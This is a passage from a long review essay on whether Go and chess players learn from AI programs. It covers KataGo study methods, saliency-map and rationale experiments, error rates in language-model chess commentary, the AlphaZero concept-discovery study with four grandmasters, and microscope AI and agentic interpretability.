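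Morse is more optimistic. He thinks openings now depend more on principles than on exact sequences, apart from a few long joseki that players still have to know. But he admits he doesn't know much about how the top professionals use their programs. He and Nam may also mean different things by "principle". "You can leave this corner early" is a useful principle, but it doesn't explain when to leave it or why.

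Teachers worry that pupils who use AI will not develop intuition like Kim Chae-young's. Ryu Dong-wan, a professional who trains about 30 young players in Seoul, says in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* that AI gives the answer so quickly that children may lose the ability to think for themselves. Children who rely on it before they understand the basics of the game may be able to solve only the problems they already know. Kim Jeong-hyeon, who is ten and won the junior section of a world youth championship, barely uses AI. He looks up some openings before a tournament but otherwise prefers to play.

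### Using the program for experiments

A player who wants reasons can first form his own theory about the game, then look at the program's numbers only to test it. Morse studies this way. He predicts that a certain way of playing will score half a point better, enters it, and perhaps finds that it scores three points worse. Then he works out why and revises his theory.

An invented example shows how this can lead to a rule. A player attacks a white group from the left, it escapes, and he loses the game. Before he turns on the analysis, he writes that he should have attacked from the right, because that would have driven the group towards his own strong stones. If this is correct, the program should give a higher win rate for the attack from the right.

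He enters both moves. The attack from the left gets 48% and the attack from the right 45%, so his theory has failed. He follows the line of play after the attack from the right and sees White escape by connecting to a single white stone near the top edge. He thinks his idea may have been sound and failed here only because of that stone.

He can test this too by removing the stone and entering both attacks again. Without the stone White is weaker everywhere, so both win rates go up, and he has to compare them with each other, not with the earlier figures. The left now gets 61% and the right 68%, so the order has reversed, as his new theory predicted. He has learned to look for stones that could help a group escape before he chooses which side to attack from, and he can use this in games that look nothing like the one he lost.

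One reversal doesn't prove the rule, and he should try it in other positions, because removing a stone can change more than he intended. He also hasn't discovered how KataGo's network produced its numbers. The explanation is his own, and the test has only failed to refute it. But that is enough to make it useful, much as Robertie's rule about risk was useful to backgammon players who didn't know how TD-Gammon worked.

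Such a session needs more than a record of the program's moves, and it depends on the order in which the player works. Morse warns that people who look at the answers first can no longer come up with a question, and he calls treating Go as an answer sheet the most toxic way to view the game. Players who start with a question and players who start with the answers use the same program with the same display, so a study that records only when the program became available can't be used to distinguish them.

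## Chess experiments with highlighted squares and reasons in words

Several researchers have run experiments with chess puzzles and endgames in which they controlled what each player saw while studying. The participants were amateurs, often beginners, so the results provide little direct evidence about what a master would learn.

### Scoring the pieces behind a move

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) developed a way to mark the pieces that matter most to a chess program's chosen move. Their method removes one piece, runs the program again, measures how its values for the legal moves change, and puts the piece back before trying the next. The kings stay on the board, because a position without a king is illegal. The resulting scores make up a saliency map.

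The hard part is deciding which changes should count. Suppose the program traps Black's queen and rook with a bishop move that works only because a white knight protects a bishop. Without the knight, the move fails. Removing White's queen also lowers the move's value, but that is because White is then much worse off whatever move is played. An older method by Iyer and colleagues scores each piece by this drop in value alone, so it would mark White's queen even though that piece has nothing to do with the trap.

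Puri and colleagues first turn the values into shares. If Q(a) is the value of move *a*, the chosen move â gets the share

P(â) = exp(Q(â)) / Σ exp(Q(a))

where the sum covers all the legal moves. Δp is the amount by which this share falls when the piece is gone. If every move loses the same amount of value, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero.

A piece can also affect the share of the chosen move by changing the other moves. For example, removing a black pawn may turn a poor move into a good one, which lowers the share of the bishop move without making it any worse. To allow for this, the method works out the shares of the remaining moves among themselves, before and after the removal, and measures the difference with a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. It then calculates

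K = 1 / (1 + D) and score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

K is 1 if the other moves keep their relative shares, and it gets closer to 0 the more those shares change. The score is high only if both K and Δp are high.

Here is an example with invented values and only three legal moves, where A is the bishop move.

| Board | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pieces | 2 | 1 | −2 | | | |
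| Knight removed | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 |
| White queen removed | −1 | −2 | −5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Black pawn removed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

A's share falls from 72% to 26% without the knight. The knight gets the highest score and the queen gets none, whereas Iyer's method would rank the queen first, with a drop of 3 compared with 2 for the knight. The pawn would have scored 0.46 if K had stayed at 1, so the correction here reduces the score of an irrelevant piece but doesn't remove it.

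The maps agree fairly well with human judgement. Three players rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and the method scored a piece that most of them had marked higher than one that most hadn't about 92% of the time. But it can't mark an empty square, even when the point of a move is an open line. It also removes only one piece at a time, so if two pieces guard the same square, it may give both a low score because either can guard it alone.

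### A highlight can give away the answer

Puri and colleagues gave fifteen puzzles, with an average difficulty rating of 1800, to forty players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players were solid amateurs but not experts. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods: their own, Iyer's, and one by Greydanus and colleagues that measures changes across all moves.

| What the player saw | Puzzles solved | Average time |
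|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| Puri and colleagues' map | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' map | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' map | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles with the new maps than without a map, and did so faster. They solved fewer with either of the older maps. (The paper's text says that Iyer's maps helped slightly, which contradicts its own table.)

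Puri and colleagues don't report a significance test or the number of attempts behind each figure. If the 600 attempts were split evenly, the 16-point gap would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The true standard error is probably larger, because attempts by the same player aren't independent.

The players had the map in view while they solved the puzzle, so the study measured aided performance, not retained learning.

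The result may be inflated even as a measure of aided performance, because the method calculates the map from the winning move. In one of the paper's examples, White wins by giving up his queen. The map marks the queen and the rook and bishop that then deliver checkmate. Someone who would never have thought of giving up the queen has only three pieces to consider, and can find the move without seeing why it works.

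Players without a map failed 43% of the puzzles. If the new map let players guess the answer to just over a third of those, that would explain the whole improvement. But Iyer's maps also depend on the winning move, and players did badly with them, so a map calculated from the answer doesn't always reveal it.

The researchers could have measured how much the highlight on the moving piece gave away by showing another group only that highlight. If that group had solved as many puzzles as the group with the full map, the rest of the map would have added nothing. They could also have taken the maps away and tested everyone on new puzzles.

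### Reasons built from an engine's score

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested people on new positions without help. They also included a group that saw only the program's move, so their study is one of the most direct comparisons between showing people moves alone and giving them reasons.

Das and Chernova generated their reasons from Stockfish's evaluation, which at the time still consisted of more than a hundred factors that people could read. The factors have different scales, so they standardised each one using its average and spread over 120 random positions. Their program ranks the factors behind a recommended move and turns the largest ones into sentences. If a pawn that can safely advance to promotion scores 1.8 and danger to the king scores 0.2 (invented numbers), the player reads about the pawn. When a player proposes a move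 that ranks in the worst third of legal moves, the program generates a warning in the same way.

Such a sentence describes a real part of Stockfish's score, but it leaves out the search. The score also had no factor for checkmate, which a beginner surely needs to hear about. Das and Chernova therefore made a second version, adding by hand whether the move captures a piece, gives check, or leads to checkmate soon. They gave these facts more weight than Stockfish's own factors.

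The participants were 60 people recruited online who knew the rules but weren't experts. Das and Chernova assigned them at random to four groups:

| Group | Help during the practice games |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Hints | The best move, highlighted |
| RGA | The best move, with reasons from Stockfish's score |
| RGA+ | The best move, with reasons from the score and the added facts |

Every participant played nine endgames against Stockfish on each of three consecutive days. They played the first three and last three without help, as tests, and the middle three with the help assigned to their group. No position appeared twice, and White could always win in fewer than five moves.

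In the test games, the RGA+ group won significantly more often and chose better moves than the group without help. It also won more often than the Hints group, though its moves were not significantly better. The groups performed about equally at first, and the differences grew over the three days. The RGA group did not significantly outperform either the Hints group or the group without help, and the Hints group did no better than the group without help.

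This is good evidence that beginners can retain more from moves with reasons than from moves alone. It is less clear that they benefited from seeing the program's own reasoning. The only version of the reasons that clearly worked included facts people had added, and the version taken purely from Stockfish's score did not beat moves alone. But the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other, so we can't say that the added facts made the difference.

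The study was also too small for its negative results to be strong evidence. With about 15 people per group, the standard error of a difference between two groups is 0.37 standard deviations, so a true difference smaller than a full standard deviation would often go undetected. Das and Chernova suspect that the two versions would have produced different results over a longer period.

The positive result is harder to extend to experts. A reminder to look for checkmate in an endgame that White can win in four moves is a valuable lesson for a beginner, but a grandmaster doesn't need it.

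### Informative and empty reasons

Perhaps any sentence would have helped, because it made people stop and look at the board. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with two basic tactics. In a *fork*, one piece attacks two others at once. In a *pin*, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

Their participants, again online workers who knew the rules, first practised on up to ten puzzles. After a wrong move, everyone saw the right one. One group saw nothing else, a second also got an empty explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got an informative one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried up to five puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was

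score = 1 / √(moves tried × seconds taken)

The average score was 0.110 for the group that saw only moves, 0.102 for the group with empty explanations, and 0.129 for the group with informative ones. For someone who finds both moves of the solution at once, these scores correspond to about 41, 48 and 30 seconds, respectively.

Informative explanations were significantly better than empty ones, so the content of the explanations mattered. But they weren't significantly better than moves alone. That difference was in the same direction as Das and Chernova's result. With only 20 to 25 people per group in the final analysis, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

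Shymanski and colleagues also excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because the person didn't finish, took more than five minutes, or made more than ten mistakes. If the explanations affected who gave up, the exclusions could have biased the comparison in either direction.

The three groups were about equally satisfied, and people rated the informative explanations no higher than the empty ones. Researchers therefore can't replace a test with a questionnaire, at least not with beginners. Because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, the study shows what correct explanations can do but not whether a program could produce them.

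### Language models as commentators

Language models can write about any position, but they play much worse than chess engines, so researchers have tried to combine an engine's analysis with a language model's prose.

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) used Stockfish to build a small tree of moves, with its best move for the player at each turn and up to three of the opponent's best replies. A language model then described the tree in words. The researchers tested descriptions by OpenAI's o3 on 30 university students, using puzzles from a chess manual. Each student solved some puzzles without a description, some with the manual's own solution, and some with o3's description. The score was the player's estimated chance of winning at the end of the puzzle.

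| Opponent's replies | No description | Manual's description | o3's description | Perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's first choice | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| The reply, out of three, that the student handled worst | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.722 |

Both descriptions helped. The one from o3 helped more than the manual's when the opponent played the expected moves, but the manual's helped slightly more when the opponent could deviate. This suggests that o3 conveyed the main line better than it conveyed the alternatives.

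This again measures aided performance, and the descriptions are designed to let the player recover the engine's moves. In a separate test, Cui and colleagues had o3 solve puzzles. It scored 0.622 without help, 0.611 with only the names of relevant concepts, such as "fork", and 0.813 with a description of Stockfish's tree. The benefit to o3 came mainly from the moves in the text, but human beginners might benefit more from the concepts than o3 did.

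To find out how often language models explain chess moves wrongly, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, asked six models to explain moves in 325 positions to an intermediate player. They split each commentary into small statements and had a language model check them with chess tools. One commentary praised a queen move for centralising the queen, attacking a bishop and preparing to enter along an open file. The queen did move to the centre, but it didn't attack the bishop, and a pawn blocked the file.

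Four of the models wrote commentary both with and without access to Stockfish and other chess tools.

| Model | Wrong statements without tools | Wrong statements with tools | Experts' ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 57.2% |

The last column shows the share of ideas from expert annotations that also appear in the model's commentary. Commentary with a low share can still be good, because a position can have more than one sound explanation.

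The true error rates are probably higher. Four experienced players agreed with the checker 83–94% of the time when it marked a claim wrong, but only 14–57% of the time when it marked a claim correct.

Tools helped most with judging whether a move was good. Without them, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 of 265 moves, but its score on this test implies that only five of those were among the 41 bad moves. With tools, it caught all 41. The remaining errors were mostly about whether a tactical idea works, and these could do a learner real harm because they are hard to spot without analysing the position.

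*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, which joins a small language model to a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The language model receives the chess network's internal activations as it writes, instead of the engine's verdict as text.

The researchers first trained the connection on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces attack a given square. Then they used examples written by GPT-5.6-Sol to teach the model what an explanation looks like. In the last stage, QUEEN picked three promising moves and explained the position after each. A second language model merged the three explanations into one for the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the chess site Lichess.

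QUEEN's explanations didn't improve as much. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, scored them 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and scored its own 3.61, although its playing strength was only 2071. A model may score its own explanations too high, and Hebbar and colleagues found that an earlier language-model judge rated 40% of mostly false commentaries as highly relevant. Still, Bhaskar and colleagues accept that false claims about patterns can remain after their training, so a student can't infer from QUEEN's strong play that its reasons are sound.

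It is also unclear whether QUEEN's reasons faithfully describe how a move was chosen. QUEEN's move differed from Leela's in 538 of 1,000 positions with at least five good moves. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela's move and attach a reason. But when the moves differ, QUEEN's text can't explain Leela's choice, and the difference doesn't show that the text describes how QUEEN chose its own move.

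Go models have similar problems. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes training data that combine KataGo's analysis of 10 million positions with 100,000 human comments. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a Go language model called LoGos on terms such as *atari*, a threat to capture stones. When the researchers changed the board slightly, the model did not reliably change its terms to match. The paper also cites earlier evidence that Go models can recommend a good move and explain it wrongly.

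No published study seems to have tested whether skilled players learn from language-model commentary on chess or Go. The students in Cui and colleagues' study could see the descriptions as they worked, and the studies of LoGos, QUEEN and commentary errors evaluated models rather than learners. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) has a more suitable design, in which some people could discuss a first puzzle with an AI assistant and everyone then solved endgame puzzles alone. But it excluded anyone who said they were skilled at the game.

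Scores earned while the help is visible are a poor substitute for a test without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people's scores while using AI overstated how well they did afterwards without it. Commentary adds the risk that a player remembers a false reason. A false reason does little damage during the lesson, because the engine's good move is also on the screen, but in a later game the player may have only the reason to guide them.

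## Teaching grandmasters concepts found inside AlphaZero

A language model can explain a chess move only in words that people already use, and the explanation may be false. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players might not have, and used examples of those ideas to teach four of the world's best chess players.

### Ideas that people already have

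AlphaZero's network processes a position in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. No one decides in advance what these numbers stand for. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the activations represent familiar chess ideas even though AlphaZero was trained without human games.

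One such idea is the bishop pair, which a player has as long as he still owns both bishops. A few lines of code can look at any position and return 1 if the player to move has the pair and 0 if he doesn't. A *linear probe* tries to give the same answer using only the activations of one layer. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept like the bishop pair, a further step converts the sum into a probability. Training leaves AlphaZero's network unchanged and adjusts the probe's weights to make its errors small, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero.

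If the probe works on new positions, the layer must contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The weights form a *concept vector*, which is a direction in the activations. The further a position's activations lie in that direction, the more of the concept the position has.

McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games. Guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, so they rescaled the scores to make 50% correct count as zero and 90% as 0.8. They also trained probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights. If those probes had done just as well, the concept would have been easy to detect from the board, and a good score would not have shown what AlphaZero had learned.

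Many human concepts passed this test. For a typical concept, the probes did badly until about 32,000 steps into AlphaZero's training and then improved quickly. Their scores rose with deeper layers up to about the tenth of twenty, then levelled off.

One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position. Its errors included twelve positions that it rated far higher for White than Stockfish's formula did, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. The formula scored the board as it stood, while AlphaZero's network had apparently allowed for the capture.

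A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose a move. Someone also has to define the concept before training the probe, so this method can find only what people already know. An earlier version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), ends with the question of whether researchers could learn something new.

### Finding a concept that nobody has named

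Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They had released a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in October 2023. They too represented a concept as a vector, but had no labels to train a probe on. To find where an unknown concept might be present, they used the lines of play that AlphaZero's tree search had preferred or rejected.

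The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Their disagreements probably come from something AlphaZero learned late in its training, which is more likely to be new to people.

In each position, AlphaZero prefers one line of play over others. If it has a reason for this, something in the activations should differ between the preferred line and a rejected one. Schut and colleagues therefore look for the simplest vector v that separates them:

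minimise ‖v‖₁

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T

Here, z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the layer's activations after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively, and T is the length of the lines. The product v · z is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a probe, and measures how much of the concept a position has. The condition requires the preferred line to have at least as much of the concept as the rejected line at every step.

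The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Making it small sets most weights to zero, so the vector keeps only the weights needed to tell the lines apart. A vector of zeros would satisfy every condition as written and have the smallest possible sum, so in practice the two sides of each condition have to differ by some minimum amount.

Suppose that the minimum is 1 and that a layer has only three activations (all the numbers here are invented).

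| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first move | (2, 1, 5) | (1, 1, 6) | (1, 0, −1) |
| After the second move | (3, 0, 4) | (2, 2, 4) | (1, −2, 0) |

After the first move, either a weight of 1 on the first activation or a weight of −1 on the third would separate the lines. After the second move, the third activation is the same in both lines, so it no longer helps. The best vector is (1, 0, 0), because it gives a difference of 1 after both moves and no vector with a smaller sum does. In the real network, one of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations, so far more vectors could separate a single pair of lines by accident.

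They reduced that room by adding more rejected lines, including some that leave the preferred line only after a move or two. They reversed the inequality for cases where AlphaZero chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary.

Many of the resulting vectors are still useless. Some represent ideas that people already know, and others fit only a single position. A vector could also pass by tracking only who is winning, since AlphaZero prefers the line that leads to the better position.

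### Filtering the candidates

Schut and colleagues tested whether a vector represented anything general by trying to teach it to another network. They searched for more positions, called *prototypes*, in which AlphaZero's preferred line had more of the concept than a rejected line at every step. They set some prototypes aside for testing and used the rest for teaching.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network. The researchers picked the latest version that chose the same move as the finished network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so that it could play chess but had not yet learned the concept. They trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on the teaching prototypes, then counted how often the two networks chose the same move on the remaining prototypes. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

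Students that learned from prototypes improved considerably more than those that learned from random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that AlphaZero needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach. This stage of the method eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The students that learned from prototypes also did better on the random positions, so the prototypes must have taught them something about good play in general, as well as anything specific to the concept. The same could be true of people who study the prototypes.

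The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. From each collection they calculated a set of basis vectors, which are building blocks that one can combine to reconstruct other vectors. The novelty of a concept is then

novelty = (error when rebuilding v from human games) − (error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games)

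A positive number means that AlphaZero's games supply better building blocks for the concept. The researchers kept a concept only if the number stayed positive regardless of how many building blocks they used, which removed a further 27.1%. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

Schut and colleagues also give more general evidence that AlphaZero contains concepts people lack. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. The difference of about 5% is suggestive, but it may only mean that AlphaZero's games reach different kinds of positions. A grandmaster can also know a concept that rarely appears in game records because opponents seldom allow it. Schut and colleagues accept that judging the novelty of a chess concept is partly subjective, and they offer their score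 as a way to avoid such judgements.

### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

All four participants held or had held a world championship title and were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each received three or four concepts that none of the others did. The study had three phases.

| Phase | Puzzles | What the player saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four for each concept | The position |
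| 2 | The same puzzles | The position with AlphaZero's move and its preferred line of play |
| 3 | Four new ones for each concept | The position |

Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to Phase 1 or Phase 3. In every phase, they asked the players to summarise their thinking in their own words. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Phase 3 tested retained learning, but not whether the players did better in tournaments.

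| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. They did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept (standard error 0.12).

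That standard error looks too small. The gain totals eleven puzzles over thirteen concepts, with eight increases, three ties and two decreases. Any set of scores that fits those results gives a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual calculation, so the narrowest possible 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept. The gain is still unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain, and one player accounted for five of the eleven extra puzzles.

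The results for single concepts are even weaker. Schut and colleagues suggest that one concept is learnable because a grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles on it to solving 2 of 4. But if he could have solved exactly two of the eight puzzles from the start and learned nothing, a random split would still put both in Phase 3 about one time in five, giving the same result.

### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

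The grandmaster missed both published Phase 1 puzzles for that concept. In one, he had to choose White's ninth move and played 9.Be3, which moves a bishop to e3. This is a natural choice because it brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead.

At first AlphaZero's move seems to achieve nothing. In the line it predicts, Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. The position is then the same as after his move, except that Black's pawn stands on h6.

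This difference matters four moves later. Black has castled, and White's queen is on d4 after a series of captures there. Black moves a knight to g4, exposing the queen to capture by a bishop. White takes the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop take the queen, and recaptures the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six together.

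Players usually sacrifice a queen for something immediate, such as checkmate. Here White just keeps bringing out his pieces. He has the better position because the pawn's advance has left Black's king exposed. Schut and colleagues write that the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

A player can learn from this line that a bishop can make a detour to provoke a weakness, and that the weakness can decide whether a much later sacrifice works. He could probably guess the first point from the move 9.Bg5 alone, but not the second. The line shows what the move is for, much as a line of play from Leela Zero does when it ends in a capture.

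The other published puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero moves its queen quietly to d2. Five moves later it pushes a pawn in front of its own king, and Black's queen takes the pawn with check. AlphaZero gives up the pawn to gain space and open the position while Black is badly placed to respond. After seeing the line, the grandmaster explained the queen move well, noting what it defended and prevented. He said that the pawn advance was "not natural".

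Schut and colleagues say the two puzzles share a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. They warn that their explanation may miss some of the concept's depth, and that it may not be clear exactly what the examples share. Their description would also fit many strong moves in master games. It is hard to tell from two examples whether the vector represents a single idea that people can't yet name, or groups positions that are similar only in the network's internal representation.

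Schut and colleagues tried to clarify the concept by graphing its relations to known ones. The graph linked it to White's control of space and to recapturing material. These links fit both puzzles, but a player can't tell from them when to play such a move.

The solutions impressed some of the best players in the world, who called the ideas "clever" and "something new". One described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". But praise for a solution isn't evidence that a player can solve the next position, and no player states a rule in the published comments that would apply to other positions.

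### What the grandmasters learned from

The grandmasters saw positions, along with AlphaZero's moves and lines of play, the same kinds of information any chess or Go player can get from a modern program. The vectors determined which positions they studied, but nobody showed them a vector, gave them a label, or described what the puzzles had in common.

Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles instead of written descriptions because a description might have been wrong, and chess coaches already give students puzzles on a common theme. This was sensible for a first attempt, but it means the study can't show whether experts benefit from seeing a network's internal concepts. At most it shows that researchers can use those concepts to choose good examples.

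The study lacks the comparison needed to support even that conclusion, because all the players studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles chosen by concept. They may have improved just because they learned to distrust their first idea. The puzzles came from positions that AlphaZero had misjudged until late in its training, so the natural move is often wrong, and a player who has just studied twelve surprising answers has good reason to look further in the next twelve. That distrust alone would have made the grandmaster look beyond 9.Be3.

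Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of priming may explain part of the improvement, but argue that it should affect top players less than weaker ones because top players routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. This is plausible, but the same players matched AlphaZero on only a quarter of the puzzles in Phase 1, so they still had a lot of room to improve despite this habit. A habit of looking for unusual moves is also less useful than knowing that these particular puzzles tend to have unusual answers.

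The scoring makes the problem worse because players get a point only for choosing AlphaZero's move, however good their own choice is. They could therefore improve their scores by learning to predict AlphaZero's moves, even where their own choices were almost as strong. A measure like win-rate loss would have given them credit for those choices.

Four comparison groups would separate the explanations.

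| What the comparison group would study | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing between the two sets of puzzles | Whether players improve through practice alone |
| Equally surprising AlphaZero positions that share no concept | Whether the choice of examples by concept matters |
| The same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves but no lines | Whether the lines of play help |
| The same puzzles and lines, with a description of the concept | Whether the concept itself helps |

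Schut and colleagues note that world-class players are few and have little time. They gave each player different concepts because they couldn't tell in advance which ones people could learn, and they wanted to test as many as possible. They present the result as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

The four grandmasters could still have served as their own comparison group. Each could have skipped one or two of his concepts in Phase 2 and been tested on them again in Phase 3. If his scores had risen as much on the skipped concepts as on the others, he would have learned something general about AlphaZero's puzzles rather than the concepts themselves. Such a study would need about 70 final puzzles on studied concepts and 70 on skipped ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 25% and 47%. That is about 35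 puzzles per player, and each was given only 12 to 16.

Other researchers can't repeat the search for concepts, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. But Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used, so anyone with access to strong players could run the missing comparisons, though no one seems to have done so yet.

The study gives stronger evidence for the value of well-chosen examples than for the value of showing the AI's reasoning. The examples did include lines of play, and the queen sacrifice suggests that a player would have learned much less from the move alone. But every grandmaster saw the lines, so the study couldn't compare learning with and without them, and this remains a judgement based on one position.

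Schut and colleagues would like to let future players enter their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, so they can learn why it rejected their ideas. The grandmaster who chose 9.Be3 could then have played on from there, tried the queen sacrifice without Black's pawn on h6, and seen it fail. Go professionals have been able to test their own moves against an AI in this way since Leela Zero.

### Learning from a model without letting it act

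The study belongs to a wider programme in which people learn what an AI system knows and then make decisions themselves. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) describes a version of this called *microscope AI*. Olah is known for his work on the insides of neural networks. Researchers would train a powerful model and examine its internals instead of using it as an agent, then use what they learned to guide their own actions.

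This approach is attractive for safety because a model that people only study doesn't carry out plans or give advice. It is also demanding, since people have to find the knowledge, understand it, and use it well enough without the model to make the effort worthwhile.

The grandmaster study tests a small part of this in a favourable setting. The researchers had full access to the network, the students were among the best players in the world, and chess gives an exact record of each player's choices. Even so, the players missed more than half the puzzles after studying, and neither they nor the researchers could say precisely what the concepts were.

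The study also departs from microscope AI because the players still learned from AlphaZero's outputs. The vectors came from inside the network, but the lessons consisted of moves and lines that AlphaZero had chosen. This is harmless in chess, where there is no reason to expect AlphaZero to mislead anyone. People would have to check such lessons independently if they didn't trust the model.

Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, has since proposed that people learn from a model by talking to it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) describe a multi-turn conversation in which a language model estimates what the person knows and adapts its explanations, and the person in turn better understands how the model reasons. They hope people could learn concepts beyond current human knowledge this way.

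AlphaZero can't hold such a conversation, but a model that could might use one to teach the bishop move. If a player said he would go straight to e3, the model could infer that he saw no difference between the two routes and prompt him to compare the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn on h6 and on h7. He could then work out for himself why the pawn matters. Good coaches teach this way, and doing so would address the main weakness of Phase 2, in which every player got a fixed line whatever he had misunderstood.

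Talking with a model gives less assurance than inspecting its network, because the person learns only what the model's answers include. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be less complete, and therefore less suitable when the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive. It relies on a cooperative model, and even a cooperative model can be wrong, as the false chess commentary from language models shows.

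Kim and colleagues also expect it to be hard to test whether it works. Each person's answers shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same lesson, and a good result may be due to the student's questions as much as the model's replies. A partial solution would be to have another group read the conversations without taking part. If the readers learned as much as the students, the content of the explanations would be enough, and if they learned less, fitting each explanation to its student would matter.

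*Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses "agentic interpretability" in a different sense, to describe models of data that are easy for AI agents, rather than people, to read. It tests this with language models as the readers, and leaves it to future user studies to determine how well the scores predict human understanding.

Schut and colleagues relied on a similar substitute when they used a network to test which concepts were teachable. All thirteen concepts in their study had passed that test, yet the grandmasters improved on only eight. Each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so some of the five failures may be due to chance. The difference in training may also matter, because the network adjusted its weights over fifty passes through the examples, while the grandmasters saw four solutions per concept and had to work out what they had in common.

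## Teaching rules and planning steps: when explanation helps and when it harms

The grandmasters had to work out for themselves what AlphaZero's puzzles had in common. When a program learns explicit rules, people can read the common idea directly. Several experiments have tested whether people learn more when they see such rules, though nearly all the participants were novices.

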